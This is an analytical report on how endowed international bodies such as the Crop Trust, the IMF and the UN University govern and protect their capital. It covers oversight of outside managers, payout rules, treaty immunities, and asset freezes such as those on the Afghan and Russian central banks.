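The Crop Trust put its investment business out to tender in 2021 and signed an agreement with Mercer Global Investments Europe in January 2022. As outsourced chief investment officer, Mercer runs the whole portfolio and selects other firms to manage parts of it. The Board attributes this choice to its "limited governance budget" in the *Global Crop Diversity Trust Investment Policy* (2024). Outsourcing is reasonable for an organisation with 56 staff, most of whom work on seeds.

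Investment management fees came to $2.0 million in 2025, including about $155,000 for the separate euro fund. They were $2.2 million in 2024, when the endowment was smaller. Many private-market funds deduct fees before they report their returns, so the full cost of managing the money is probably higher.

The Board sets a target for each type of asset and a range within which Mercer can move:

| Type of asset | Target | Range |
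|---|---|---|
| Shares | 55% | 30–80% |
| Bonds | 15% | 10–40% |
| Private markets | 20% | 0–40% |
| Other alternatives | 10% | 0–25% |

These ranges are wide. If share prices fell by 40%, a $400 million fund would lose $128 million on its shares at the top of the range and $48 million at the bottom. The policy also calls for the fund to be considerably less volatile than world shares, which should keep Mercer from holding shares near the top of the range. But after a large loss, it could be hard to tell whether the Board's targets or Mercer's decisions were to blame.

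The policy includes a market index weighted according to the Board's targets, which could settle the question. If the fund did worse than this index, Mercer's choices and fees would probably be the reason. But the Board receives the index "for information only" and instead judges the fund against US inflation plus 4%. That target is a sensible test of whether the endowment can afford its payout but a poor test of the manager, because almost any manager would have missed it in 2022 and met it in 2025. The Board could use both measures at no extra cost.

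Mercer also supplies much of the information the Trust uses to supervise it. It measures the fund's performance, periodically reviews the policy that limits its own discretion, and maintains the list of excluded investments. In 2024 the Trust's management set up a Sustainability Committee to advise the Investment Committee on climate risk. Its investment adviser is Mercer LLC, a sister company of the manager, according to the Crop Trust (2026). Mercer LLC trains the committee's members and guides the climate target, and the manager provides the emissions figures that show whether the fund has met it.

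The Trust's conflict-of-interest rules do not cover this arrangement because they are mostly about individuals. A firm cannot manage the Trust's money if it employs a committee member, a member of staff or a close relative of either. Anyone who has invested personal money with one of the Trust's managers must stay out of decisions where a conflict may arise. There is no sign that Mercer has abused its position, but an adviser from another firm would be easier to trust.

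### Climate targets and exclusions

The Trust aims to bring the net carbon emissions of its portfolio to zero by 2040, with an interim target of a 55% cut by 2030 compared with the end of 2019. By the end of 2023, the emissions intensity of its listed investments had fallen by 33.5%, ahead of the 27.5% target for that date.

Emissions intensity is a company's emissions per dollar of sales, so it can fall while total emissions rise. The figure also leaves out private markets, which have since grown to 26% of the dollar fund.

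The Trust also bans direct investment in food commodities, such as contracts on the price of wheat. A food-security organisation would find it hard to explain profiting from a food shortage. Otherwise, the Trust prefers to press companies to change rather than sell its shares in them, and it leaves most exclusions to Mercer.

A board could misuse the power to set these limits, although the limits themselves seem harmless. If it can exclude food commodities, it can also exclude the government bonds of a country its members dislike. Founders of a more political body should state in advance the grounds on which it may exclude an investment.

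### Who checks the board

The Board appoints the auditor, but the audit results also go to the Donors' Council and the treaty's governing body, which makes it hard to hide bad results. PwC gave the 2025 accounts a clean opinion in April 2026.

The Trust has no internal auditors, the staff who test an organisation's controls during the year. Two consultancies pointed this out, but in 2024 the Board's finance committee decided that the Trust did not need any yet. The external reviewers agreed, given the Trust's size. The decision seems fair because the money is already with outside firms, though the same decision would not be fair for an inspectorate with billions of dollars.

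The reviewers were more worried about the Board's knowledge of investing, and thought the Board should strengthen it. The Board accepted their report's findings even though the report gave an impossible benchmark return, which is good evidence for their concern. They also found that, apart from financial limits, no document sets out which decisions belong to the Board and which to the staff. It is therefore unclear, for instance, when the staff need the Board's approval to spend endowment money on a new activity.

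### When the investor also advises governments

The IMF has a conflict of interest that the Crop Trust does not. It negotiates loans with governments in trouble and sees confidential figures on their finances. If it also chose which government bonds to buy, it could profit from what it knew, or treat a government leniently because it held that government's bonds. Even a routine sale could start a panic if traders took it as a sign that the IMF had lost confidence in the country.

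When the IMF was planning its endowment, its executive directors separated the people with inside information from the people who trade. Under the framework in the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2012), the Executive Board sets the strategy, management carries it out, and external managers make specific investment decisions. The directors also wanted the external managers to mostly follow market indexes, and they excluded activities that would look especially bad.

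The IMF's 2022 rules put this into practice:

- External managers run all the assets, apart from central bank deposits, claims on the Bank for International Settlements, and money the IMF is moving from one manager to another.
- All investments must be passive, except shares in emerging markets, which make up 10% of the target portfolio. A passive manager buys whatever is in an index and does not pick investments.
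- The managing director must put safeguards in place against short selling and financial leverage. Short selling is a bet that a price will fall, and the IMF could hardly bet against the bonds of its own members.
- Managers can use derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, only for purposes such as hedging currencies and reducing costs.

Government bonds must also have a credit rating of at least BBB+ when the endowment buys them. Governments that need an IMF loan usually have a lower rating, so the endowment should seldom own their bonds. If a rating later falls below the limit, the managers must sell the bonds within three months. Because this rule forces the sale, nobody can accuse the IMF of selling on inside information, but the IMF might have to sell a country's bonds at a bad price while negotiating a rescue with that country.

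Some conflict of interest remains because the target portfolio includes 15% in government bonds from around the world and 10% in inflation-linked US bonds, which give the IMF a financial interest in some of the economies it assesses. The directors who vote on loans also decide how much to invest in emerging markets. In 2018 they moved money from emerging-market bonds to emerging-market shares to improve the balance of risk and return, according to the IMF's *The Acting Chair’s Summing Up Review of the Investment Account* (2018). This left fewer bonds from governments that might need a loan, but an IMF programme also affects share prices.

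An outside law firm told the directors in 2018 that the conflict-of-interest policies had worked, but recommended a stronger role for the official responsible for them.

Passive investing also makes it easier to assign blame. A manager who tracks an index only has to explain any difference between the fund's returns and the index's, while the Board is responsible for the choice of index. But an index fund has to invest in every company or government in the index, including any that the body would rather avoid.

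### What the IMF's Board can still change

The IMF's directors kept the most important decisions, including the return target, the asset mix, the list of permitted assets and the spending policy. Each director casts the votes of the countries he or she represents, and a country's share of the votes depends largely on the size of its economy. Under the IMF's Articles of Agreement, changing the investment rules takes 70% of the total votes, while deciding how to use a year's income takes only a majority of the votes cast.

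The directors have used their power over spending. In 2018 they generally agreed that the endowment should eventually pay a constant sum in real terms, with safeguards for its capital. But most wanted it to pay nothing for another three years so that it could build up a cushion. The endowment was already five years old, so this meant eight years without a payout, which a body with no other income could not have survived.

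The United Nations University has less control over its endowment than either the Crop Trust or the IMF. The UN Secretary-General is responsible for investing it and has delegated the work to the official who oversees the investments of the UN staff pension fund. The university's own Council approves its budget, and the UN Board of Auditors checks its accounts. This arrangement prevents Japan, the host and founding donor, from controlling the capital. But if the investments do badly, the university has to cut its spending, even though its own leaders did not make the investment decisions.

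### The S3i losses at UNOPS

UNOPS, the UN Office for Project Services, manages building and purchasing projects for governments and other UN agencies for a fee. Over the years it saved part of these fees in a reserve, then used some of it for Sustainable Investments in Infrastructure and Innovation (S3i), a programme that was meant to support projects such as affordable housing and earn a return.

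Like an endowment, S3i invested capital that no donor had to renew. Its poor result shows that independence from donors is not enough on its own.

UNOPS placed roughly $60 million through S3i. Most of the loans went to a single group, Sustainable Housing Solutions (SHS), and its affiliates, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Devex's *What went wrong with UNOPS' ambitious impact investing initiative* reports that the Singapore-based company received tens of millions of dollars to develop plans for more than a million homes. By the end of 2021, UNOPS had recorded $39.02 million in bad-debt allowances and impairments on S3i, about two-thirds of the money. (These are estimates of what it would fail to recover, so the final loss could be higher or lower.)

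The UN's internal investigators opened an inquiry, and the head of UNOPS resigned in May 2022. The UN's lawyers took charge of recovering the money. UNOPS's board also commissioned two reviews from the accounting firm KPMG, one into the causes of the failure, according to KPMG's *Executive Summary Third party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms*.

Two ordinary controls would have prevented most of the damage. UNOPS chose its borrowers itself, with no independent manager between its leaders and the companies that wanted its money, and it had no effective limit on lending to a single group. A limit of 5% of the $60 million would have capped its loss on SHS at $3 million.

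The source of the money probably weakened supervision. Denmark has pointed out that it gave nothing to S3i, although it had paid UNOPS fees for managing projects. Once a government has paid a fee for finished work, it has little reason to ask what happens to the money. UNOPS also shares its Executive Board with the UN Development Programme and the UN Population Fund, which leaves the Board less time for UNOPS's investments.

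The audit opinions did not raise the alarm either. The UN Board of Auditors gave UNOPS an unqualified opinion for 2021, meaning that the accounts were fairly presented, though it drew attention to S3i. UNOPS acknowledges that the auditors also made recommendations about S3i and about its partnerships with SHS and another organisation, We Are The Oceans. According to UNOPS's *Report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2025), the opinion for 2024 was the thirteenth unqualified opinion in a row, so the run covers the whole S3i affair. An organisation that loses $39 million still has accurate accounts if it records the loss correctly, so states that want to know whether an endowed body invests sensibly have to ask someone to examine the investments.

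### The power to amend the spending rule

The Crop Trust's 4% spending limit is in its investment policy, not its constitution. The Board can amend the policy after consulting the donors, and the limit is already "subject to the discretion of the Board". The constitution is much harder to amend, because a change needs the votes of three-quarters of the voting members (nine when all 11 seats are filled) and then the approval of the states that signed the Trust's founding agreement. Three members can therefore block a change to the constitution, but the constitution doesn't give them a veto over the spending limit.

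There is also no minimum payout. For 2025 the Board could have approved 1% of the three-year average instead of 3.7%, for a payout of about $3 million. That would have kept the principal safe, but the genebanks would have lost most of their support.

For an inspectorate, a cut in the payout is a more realistic threat than the seizure of its capital. A group of states with enough votes on the board could make the cut without breaking any rule. They could call it prudent, and they might be right. The Trust's Board lowered its limit to 2.86% for 2023, after the losses of 2022, and an outsider would struggle to tell a cautious cut like that from a hostile one.

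A board can also do harm by raising the payout too much. The staff would probably welcome the money at first, but the fund would shrink and the body would end up asking governments for yearly contributions again.

Technical rules can matter almost as much as the percentage. Suppose the Trust received a $100 million gift at the start of a year. Under the normal formula, only four of the 12 quarters in the next average would include the gift, so the limit would rise by $1.3 million. But the policy lets the Trust adjust past values to reflect a large gift, which would raise the limit by the full $4 million, or $2.7 million more in the first year.

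Requiring a large majority can protect a body's budget or endanger it, depending mainly on what happens when members cannot agree. If the payout needs 70% of the votes each year, states with 31% can stop the body's funding altogether. If the payout is automatic and changing it takes 70%, the same 31% can block cuts to the budget.

Founders should therefore write the payout formula into the founding treaty, with a minimum and a maximum, and have the money paid automatically. The board might set the payout between 3% and 5% of the fund's average value each year. Changes to those limits could require a large majority and take effect only after three years, so that states could not use a change to punish a particular finding. A mistake in the formula would also take years to correct, but the delay should not be fatal because a percentage payout shrinks with the fund.

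Automatic funding would also continue if the body were lazy or badly run. States would have given up the simplest way of forcing it to improve, which is withholding money, so they would need another way to hold it to account. The Crop Trust's constitution has one worth copying, which lets either the donors or the treaty's governing body call for an extraordinary outside review without threatening the budget.

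## Whether states can freeze, reclaim or redirect the capital

A state that can no longer cut a body's yearly budget may target its capital instead. Shares and bonds are entries in the books of banks and depositories, which must obey the government of the country where they operate. That government can freeze the assets without taking them, so the body still owns them but cannot sell them or collect the income. For a body that depends on this income, a freeze is about as bad as confiscation while it lasts.

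No government appears to have frozen the endowment of an international organisation. But governments have recently frozen far larger sums belonging to central banks, and US sanctions have made banking difficult for an international court.

### What the treaties protect

The United Nations has some of the broadest protection. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) gives the UN's assets immunity from legal process "wherever located and by whomsoever held", including when a bank holds them. Member states may not confiscate the assets or interfere with them in any other way, whether through courts, officials or new laws. The UN can also hold any currency and move its money between countries free of financial controls.

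The ban on "any other form of interference" matters most for an endowment because it covers freezes as well as seizures. The United Nations University has this protection because it is part of the UN. The IMF has similar immunities under its own Articles of Agreement.

A newly founded body outside the UN has to negotiate its own protection. The Crop Trust's constitution requires it to sign a headquarters agreement with its host country, granting it the immunities that international organisations customarily have. According to FAO's *Location of the Headquarters of the Global Crop Diversity Trust* (2011), the Trust's board accepted Germany's offer to host it only on condition that the Trust and Germany could settle this agreement. It is better to settle the agreement before staff move, because the body has much less bargaining power afterwards. But an agreement with Germany binds only Germany,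 and a global portfolio also depends on other countries.

### American law and the Jam case

American companies make up around 60% of the value of world share indexes, so US law matters to almost any large endowment. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 protects bodies that the United States takes part in and that the president has designated. The list in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* includes the UN, the IMF and the inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons. The Crop Trust is not on the list, although the United States is one of its largest donors.

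The Act is weaker than the UN convention. It makes a designated body's assets immune from search and confiscation but does not mention freezing, and a US official could argue that a freeze is not a confiscation because the owner stays the same. The president can also limit a body's immunities, or revoke its designation because of abuse "or for any other reason". So far, presidents have mostly revoked the designations of bodies that had closed or been replaced, such as the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. But a president could still reduce or remove the protection of an inspectorate that relied on the Act alone.

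The Supreme Court narrowed the protection further in 2019. Fishermen and farmers in India had sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, over damage from a coal power station it helped finance. The corporation claimed the nearly absolute immunity that foreign governments had when Congress passed the Act.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.*, the US Supreme Court held that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which generally does not cover commercial activities, as The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Foreign Relations 3d* explains. The ruling reversed decades of precedent, according to Perkins and Pei's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019). Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the Court should have given more weight to the purpose of the International Organizations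 Immunities Act and the consequences of the ruling. Lower courts still dismissed the lawsuit later because it concerned conduct in India rather than the United States.

An endowed body engages in commercial activity when it invests. If it disputed fees with an American investment manager, the manager could probably sue it in a US court. A company that objected to an inspection report would have a much weaker case, since inspecting is not a commercial activity.

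The Court also noted that the Act only sets a default, and that a founding treaty can grant more immunity. Founders who want the United States as a member should therefore put the immunities in the treaty. Congress could still pass a later law that overrides the treaty in American courts, but the United States would then be breaching its obligations to the other members.

### The Afghan central bank's reserves

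The US Treasury froze the Afghan central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 15 August 2021, the day the Taliban captured Kabul, according to the Second Circuit's *En Banc Order* (2026). The account held about $7 billion, according to *Havlish v. Taliban*, a post on TLB, a blog about cross-border lawsuits.

In February 2022, President Biden's order *Protecting Certain Property of Da Afghanistan Bank* (White House, 2022) put the freeze on a new legal basis. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block foreign property in the United States after declaring a national emergency. Biden gave no advance notice, reasoning that an owner who was warned could move the money instantly, so an endowed body should expect no warning either.

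The United States then set aside $3.5 billion for the benefit of the Afghan people and moved it to a new foundation in Geneva, the Afghan Fund, in September 2022. US and Swiss officials sit on the foundation's board with two Afghan economists. The US Treasury still wanted reforms at the Afghan central bank before it would support any payments to the bank, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Audit fails to win U.S. backing for release of Afghan central bank* (2023).

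The foundation had $4.11 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Afghan Fund's *Statement* (2026). The growth of about $610 million is roughly what safe dollar deposits would have earned, which suggests the foundation has paid out almost nothing. Its board approved a disbursement policy in June 2026, nearly four years after the foundation was set up. The capital has remained safe, but the central bank that owned it has been unable to use it for five years.

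The other $3.5 billion is still in New York. Victims of the September 11 attacks and the 1998 bombings of two US embassies tried to claim it, but an appeals court ruled in August 2025 that the central bank's immunity as part of a foreign state protected the money (Reuters, *September 11, embassy bombing victims cannot seize Afghan bank assets*, 2025). In March 2026 the court declined to rehear the case, though five of its judges wanted to (TLB, *Havlish v. Taliban*, 2026).

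The victory did not release the money. President Trump had already extended the emergency for another year (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Widespread Humanitarian Crisis*, 2026). Immunity from lawsuits protects assets from private claimants, but a government can still freeze them by order.

An endowment with immunities like the UN's would be in a better legal position than Afghanistan's central bank, because the United States had never promised by treaty to leave that bank's reserves alone. The United States also does not recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, so it could say it was protecting the money from people with no right to it. But even a body with a good legal case could go without its money for years while the dispute continued.

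### The Russian assets at Euroclear

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned transactions involving the reserves of the Russian central bank. The United States and its allies took similar steps, and together they immobilised about $300 billion, nearly half of Russia's reserves. Roughly €190 billion of this was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels.

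Most of the assets at Euroclear were bonds. As they matured, Euroclear received cash that it could not pass on to Russia. It invested this cash and earned about €6.9 billion in interest in 2024. Because Euroclear did not owe its customers interest on such cash, the EU concluded that the profit did not belong to Russia. In May 2024 it decided to spend almost all of the after-tax profit on Ukraine.

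In December 2025 the EU made the freeze on Russia's assets indefinite. Until then, its members had to renew it unanimously every six months, so a single government could have ended it. They also considered lending the frozen cash itself to Ukraine, but Belgium feared that it would have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the plan. The EU agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

The treatment of the interest is the most worrying part for an endowed body, which depends on its earnings. The EU left Russia's claim to the principal in place but spent the earnings. Founders should make sure their contract with the custodian gives the body ownership of any income on blocked cash. A government could still override the contract by law, but it would then have to take the money openly instead of relying on the contract's wording.

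European governments justify freezing Russia's assets as a response to a war of aggression. They could hardly use this argument against an inspectorate that had published an unwelcome report, so breaking the inspectorate's treaty immunities would be much harder to defend. The Russian case is better evidence of what custodians will do than of what the law permits. Euroclear complied once the EU had acted, although Russia was one of its largest clients.

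### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court has no endowment and is funded mainly by its members' dues. In February 2025 President Trump used the same emergency powers to authorise sanctions on people involved in its investigations of Americans and US allies such as Israel. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, but not the court itself.

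Some International Criminal Court officials under American sanctions lost bank accounts and credit cards, even in Europe. A European bank may have no legal duty to obey an American sanctions order, but it needs access to dollar payments and earns little from one judge's current account. In 2025 the court paid its staff months in advance and looked for other suppliers of banking services and software, in case the United States sanctioned the whole institution.

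The United States has not joined the treaty that grants the court its immunities, so they did not prevent the sanctions. An inspectorate whose treaty included the United States would have a stronger legal claim. But an endowment would not solve the banking problem. Even a body with billions of dollars in accessible investments needs a bank to pay salaries, and its inspectors need personal accounts to receive them.

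The investment manager is exposed in the same way. The Crop Trust's manager, Mercer, belongs to an American group and would find it very hard to keep a client that the United States had sanctioned. A body that expects conflict with a powerful state should have a second manager in another country ready to take over.

### Claims from inside

States can also try to recover or redirect the capital under the body's own rules. The rules differ a good deal between the three main cases:

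| | A member leaves | The body closes | The purpose changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop Trust | The founding agreement provides no refund | Endowment money goes back to the original donors, unless they agree to pass it on | Three-quarters of the voting board members and a majority of the member states must approve |
| United Nations University | It has no member states of its own | The UN General Assembly would presumably decide | The General Assembly can amend the charter |
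| IMF | The state gets back its subscription, less its debts, but no share of the endowment | Members share what is left after debts | Three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, must approve |

The *Agreement for the Establishment of the Global Crop Diversity Trust* lets a state leave the Crop Trust on three months' notice. This provision doesn't apply to most of the large donors, because they never joined. Of the nine governments that have given the most, only Germany, Australia, Sweden and Switzerland are among the 28 member states that the Crop Trust lists. The United States, Norway and the United Kingdom gave a total of $143.6 million as non-members.

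A donor that wanted its money back would therefore have to rely on its own gift agreement. The Trust can accept gifts with conditions, which could include a refund. Founders should at least require the body to publish every gift agreement, since a refund clause could bring back the threat of withholding that the endowment was supposed to remove.

The Trust's dissolution clause is more troubling. The constitution does not specify how the donors would divide the investment gains. If they divided the $398 million in proportion to their gifts, the United States would receive about $109 million, or $27 million more than it gave. Closing the Trust takes nine of the 11 votes on a full board and the agreement of the member states, so the donors are unlikely to close it for the money. But a similar clause would be a bad idea for an inspectorate, because the states with the most to fear from inspections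 would receive a large payment for voting to close it.

A safer rule would require that, if the body closes, its capital pass to another organisation with the same purpose. Some donors would reasonably object that they might not like the new organisation. The treaty could name the successor in advance or let a court choose it, so that the states voting for closure could not pick one that posed no threat to them.

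The donors also have little control over a change in the Trust's purpose. Fifteen of the 28 member states can approve a constitutional amendment, even if none of the fifteen is a large donor. The board has to adopt the amendment first, which is a serious obstacle. The states that belong to the Plant Treaty can influence the Trust more easily, because their governing body can give it "overall policy guidance" without an amendment, although the Trust still makes its own decisions about grants.

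Japan founded the endowment of the United Nations University, but it has only one vote among the 193 members of the General Assembly and could not stop a majority from changing the university's purpose. At the IMF, the United States alone has enough votes to block a change to the Articles, which set out the IMF's purpose. Abolishing the IMF's endowment would be much easier, because the IMF's investment rules allow 70% of the votes to close the account that contains it. The money would then return to the IMF's general resources.

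### Several custodians and currencies

The simplest defence against a freeze is to avoid keeping all the assets in one country. Take a body with a $100 million budget and a $2.5 billion endowment that earns 4% after inflation. It divides the fund equally among four countries, and some of them freeze their share:

| Share frozen | Capital still available | Payout at 4% | How long the full $100 million budget could continue |
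|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 billion | $100 million | Indefinitely |
| One quarter | $1.875 billion | $75 million | 35 years |
| Half | $1.25 billion | $50 million | 17 years |
| Three quarters | $625 million | $25 million | 7 years |

Even if two of the four countries froze their share, the body could operate at full capacity for 17 years, longer than most governments last. Doing so would spend down its available capital, so its spending rule would need an exception for a freeze. Without one, a cap of 6% of the fund's value, for example, would limit the payout to $75 million once half the assets were frozen.

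Extra custodians are fairly cheap, probably a few hundred thousand dollars a year for a fund of this size. Making sure that the assets are really in different countries is harder. If a body buys American shares through a bank in Singapore, the bank usually holds them through other firms, and the chain ends at a depository in New York. The United States could freeze the shares there, even though the body's account is in Singapore.

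To avoid this risk, the body would have to own few or no American assets, and even then most dollar payments pass through American banks. Leaving out the world's largest stock market makes a fund less diversified and could lower its return. If the real return fell from 4% to 3.5%, a $100 million budget would need $2.86 billion of capital instead of $2.5 billion. A body could reasonably keep a third of its fund in the United States and accept that it might lose access to that third.

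Russia had spread its reserves across dollars, euros, pounds and yen, but lost access to all of them within days because the governments issuing those currencies acted together. It could still use its gold, which was in Russia, and its Chinese currency. Diversification therefore protects against a freeze only when the countries involved are unlikely to act together, and allies should count as one country in the table above. An inspectorate with no territory of its own would find it harder than Russia did to store gold beyond any state's reach.

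### A neutral country

Switzerland, the traditional choice for custody, has a large financial industry and long experience with international organisations. But in 2022 it adopted the EU's sanctions and immobilised about 7 billion Swiss francs of Russian central bank assets. A neutral country can have good reasons to join sanctions, and a small one may find it hard to refuse its largest trading partners. The Afghan Fund also shows that moving money to Geneva does not remove American influence if the United States helps choose the board.

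The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks and some international organisations, offers stronger protection. Its treaty immunities cover the deposits it holds, and the Afghan Fund keeps its money there. But the bank offers deposits and other low-risk investments, so it could not run an ordinary endowment. If a body kept two years' payouts ($200 million) there and earned 1% after inflation instead of 4%, it would give up about $6 million a year. The body would also depend on the bank being willing to keep it as a customer, and the bank complied with the sanctions on Russia in 2022.

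### Making gifts irrevocable

A founding treaty could rule out refunds and prohibit freezes by name. It could say that:

- A gift becomes final when the donor pays it, and no later agreement can add a right to a refund.
- Members may not freeze the body's assets or income, or stop banks from serving the body and its staff.
- These duties continue for 20 years after a member leaves.

Without a rule that continues to protect existing assets after withdrawal, a state that needs to give only three months' notice could leave and legally freeze the assets soon afterwards, unless another agreement prevented it. Investment treaties often include such a rule. The Energy Charter Treaty, for instance, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

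These clauses cost nothing to administer, but they would make the capital harder to raise. A finance ministry may hesitate to give a body $500 million that it could never recover, even if the body became corrupt or abandoned its purpose. The treaty could make one exception and let an independent tribunal transfer the capital to another organisation if it found that the body no longer did its job. The donor would not get the money back, so it would have no financial reason to bring a false complaint.

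The clauses also bind only the states that join, and a determined government can freeze the assets and argue about the treaty afterwards. International courts often take years to decide a case, so founders should plan for the body to outlast the dispute by keeping at least three years' payouts where its most powerful members cannot easily reach them.

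## How independent endowed bodies have been in practice

States can influence what a body does even if they leave its capital alone. Jörn Ege and Michael Bauer's *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations* (2017) distinguishes between a secretariat's autonomy of will, which is its ability to form its own view of what to do, and its autonomy of action, which is its ability to carry that out. An endowment mostly helps with action. It is harder to tell whether it also frees a body to choose its own work. The United Nations University has the longest record on this question.

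### The university's budget

Under its charter, the university is entitled to autonomy within the UN, including the freedom to choose its research subjects and express its views. The charter also requires all the university's money to come from voluntary contributions and the income earned on them.

The early leaders of the United Nations University hoped for an endowment of around $500 million, or roughly $3 billion in today's money, but never came close. The fund stood at about $370 million in 2018 (Rogers, 2018, *Inside the UN's little-known think tank*). The university now withdraws 4.5% of the fund's average value over five years, and expects this to provide about $18 million a year in 2026 and 2027. That implies an average value of about $400 million, only 8% more than in 2018. US prices rose by nearly 20% between 2018 and the middle of that five-year period, so the fund has probably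 lost some purchasing power.

The university budgets for two years at a time. The figures below come from United Nations University's *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025) and, for 2024–2025, from United Nations University's *Annual Report 2025* (2026):

| Period | Endowment income | Total spending | Endowment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | $29.0 million | $104.1 million | 28% |
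| 2020–2021 | $27.5 million | $101.4 million | 27% |
| 2022–2023 | $32.9 million | $120.9 million | 27% |
| 2024–2025 (revised budget) | $34.8 million | $127.5 million | 27% |
| 2026–2027 (first budget) | $35.9 million | $118.3 million | 30% |

The endowment's 30% share of the 2026–2027 budget will probably fall, because the university's first budget for each period includes only money that donors have already confirmed. In the first budget for 2024–2025, the endowment's share was 31%.

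The standard example of an endowed university gets a little over a quarter of its budget from its endowment and much more from donors. In 2017 it received $31.9 million from 17 governments and 69 other contributors, about twice what the endowment was providing each year. In 2025 it received $39.8 million in contributions, including $8.9 million from Germany. It depends most on the governments that host its institutes, which gave $20.4 million that year, about half of all contributions and nearly three quarters of what governments gave.

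### Institutes with and without capital

The university's institutes share a charter and a governing Council, but their finances differ widely, which allows a rough comparison. Early host governments often gave capital, while later ones offered only running costs for a fixed period.

| Institute | Location | Budget, 2026–2027 | Share from the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Caracas | $1.1 million | 93% |
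| Digital technology | Macau | $5.8 million | 75% |
| Global health | Kuala Lumpur | $6.2 million | 64% |
| Policy research | New York | $6.6 million | 45% |
| Development economics | Helsinki | $19.7 million | 27% |
| Sustainability | Tokyo | $9.3 million | 11% |
| Environment and human security | Bonn | $12.0 million | 2% |
| Water | Richmond Hill, Canada | $8.8 million | none |
| Environmental resources | Dresden | $4.8 million | none |

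The Caracas programme is the best evidence that capital helps a body survive. Venezuela's economy collapsed in the 2010s. The government provides the programme's premises but no new money in its current budget, yet the programme can still spend over $500,000 a year. A programme that relied on yearly Venezuelan grants would probably have closed.

The university can lose programmes that depend on annual funding rather than capital. Iceland paid each year for four training programmes that ran under the university's name, in geothermal energy, fisheries, land restoration and gender equality. In 2020 Iceland's government preferred a different partner and moved all four to UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, where they continued.

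The university's managers also describe institutes without significant endowments as vulnerable to changes in donors' preferences. The Council has urged caution about founding new institutes unless the host provides substantial capital.

But the best-endowed institutes are also among the smallest. The Helsinki institute receives more endowment income than any other, yet it raises most of its budget elsewhere because it has grown far beyond what its capital can support. Endowed institutes also run short of money. The university plans to spend $14.1 million of its reserves in 2026–2027, half the amount it expected to hold at the end of 2025. Some of this will fill gaps in New York and Macau and replace lost core funding in Helsinki.

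### Whether project money shaped the research

David Malone, then the university's rector, claimed in 2018 that it had much more freedom than other UN agencies because its money was not tied to the interests of member countries. As rector, he had a motive to say this, and the same article gives reason to doubt it. Rogers reports that headquarters leaves the institutes largely alone, but that the host country's interests and the researchers' expertise often determine their projects.

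The work in the United Nations University's latest annual report fits this description:

- The Tokyo institute has a unit in Ishikawa, a prefecture on Japan's west coast. The prefecture and its capital, Kanazawa, each gave about $170,000 in 2025, and the unit advised on recovery from the 2024 earthquake there.
- The Dresden institute, which has no endowment income, works on restoring former coal mines in the nearby Lusatia region.
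- The Bonn institute studies how insurance can protect poor communities from climate disasters. The university's donors in 2025 included the Munich Climate Insurance Initiative, which gave $376,000, and the foundation of the reinsurer Munich Re.

None of this is improper, and the researchers may well have chosen these subjects anyway. But governments and companies are unlikely to pay for research that doesn't interest them. Project money probably affects the university's choice of questions more than its findings, and there is no evidence here that a donor has changed a finding.

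The university's researchers criticise the UN. Richard Gowan, then a fellow at the New York centre, spoke openly in the media about the Security Council's failings, and a paper from the centre examined the legitimacy of UN sanctions. This is real freedom of expression, and endowment income probably helps, since it covers almost half of the centre's budget. But the university receives nothing from the UN's regular budget, so it has no funding to lose there. A better test would be an institute in Bonn publishing something that embarrassed the German government, and Rogers gives no example of this.

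### The Crop Trust's growing projects

The share of the Crop Trust's genebank grants paid from its endowment rose from 10% in 2015 to 54% in 2024, according to an external review that the Trust commissioned. The rest came from donors' project funding. Germany and Norway are the largest government donors, and each has provided 17% of all the funding the Trust has received.

The rising share suggests growing independence, but the Trust's priorities shifted toward projects. It planned to concentrate on the endowment and do fewer projects between 2014 and 2024. Instead, it went from one large project in 2015 to four at the end of 2024. Some staff told the reviewers that they were overstretched and that quality had sometimes suffered. Some partners worried that the Trust was neglecting the endowment, which they saw as its main purpose.

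The reviewers defend the projects, which fall within the Trust's constitution and fill real gaps. National genebanks, which benefit most, rated the Trust's relevance to their priorities at 4.8 out of 5. The expansion still departed from the Trust's own strategy, in the direction donors preferred. When an endowment covers only part of what a body wants to do, the body has a reason to follow donors' preferences to fund the rest.

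The endowment also helps pay for fundraising. It paid no salaries directly before 2021, but by 2024 it covered 59% of salaries in the external affairs team, which handles fundraising and communications. That team had grown from 5 people to 14 over the decade.

The loss of American aid in 2025 affected the Trust less than most organisations in the field. The US gift stayed in the endowment, and the payout rose that year. The damage was mostly indirect, because the United States had been one of the largest funders of CGIAR, whose pooled funds pay for much of the genebanks' work. Other governments were cutting aid too, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, projected that aid would fall by 9–17% in 2025. The Trust's existing work is fairly safe, but its growth is at risk because it must find several hundred million dollars of new capital without the United States, its second-largest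 endowment donor, while most of its other donors are short of money.

### The IMF's income and its board

The IMF is the most financially independent of the three, though mainly because of its loans. In recent years lending alone has earned more than the IMF's running costs, which are about $1.5 billion a year. At its target return, the endowment would provide just under $200 million a year, or about an eighth of those costs.

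Lending income depends on countries being in financial trouble. By 2007 several large borrowers had repaid early and the IMF was running short of money. A committee led by the banker Andrew Crockett recommended selling some of its gold to create an endowment, so that the IMF would no longer rely on interest from a few borrowers to pay for work that benefited everyone. In 2008 the Executive Board also decided to cut running costs by $100 million over three years and eliminate about 380 posts.

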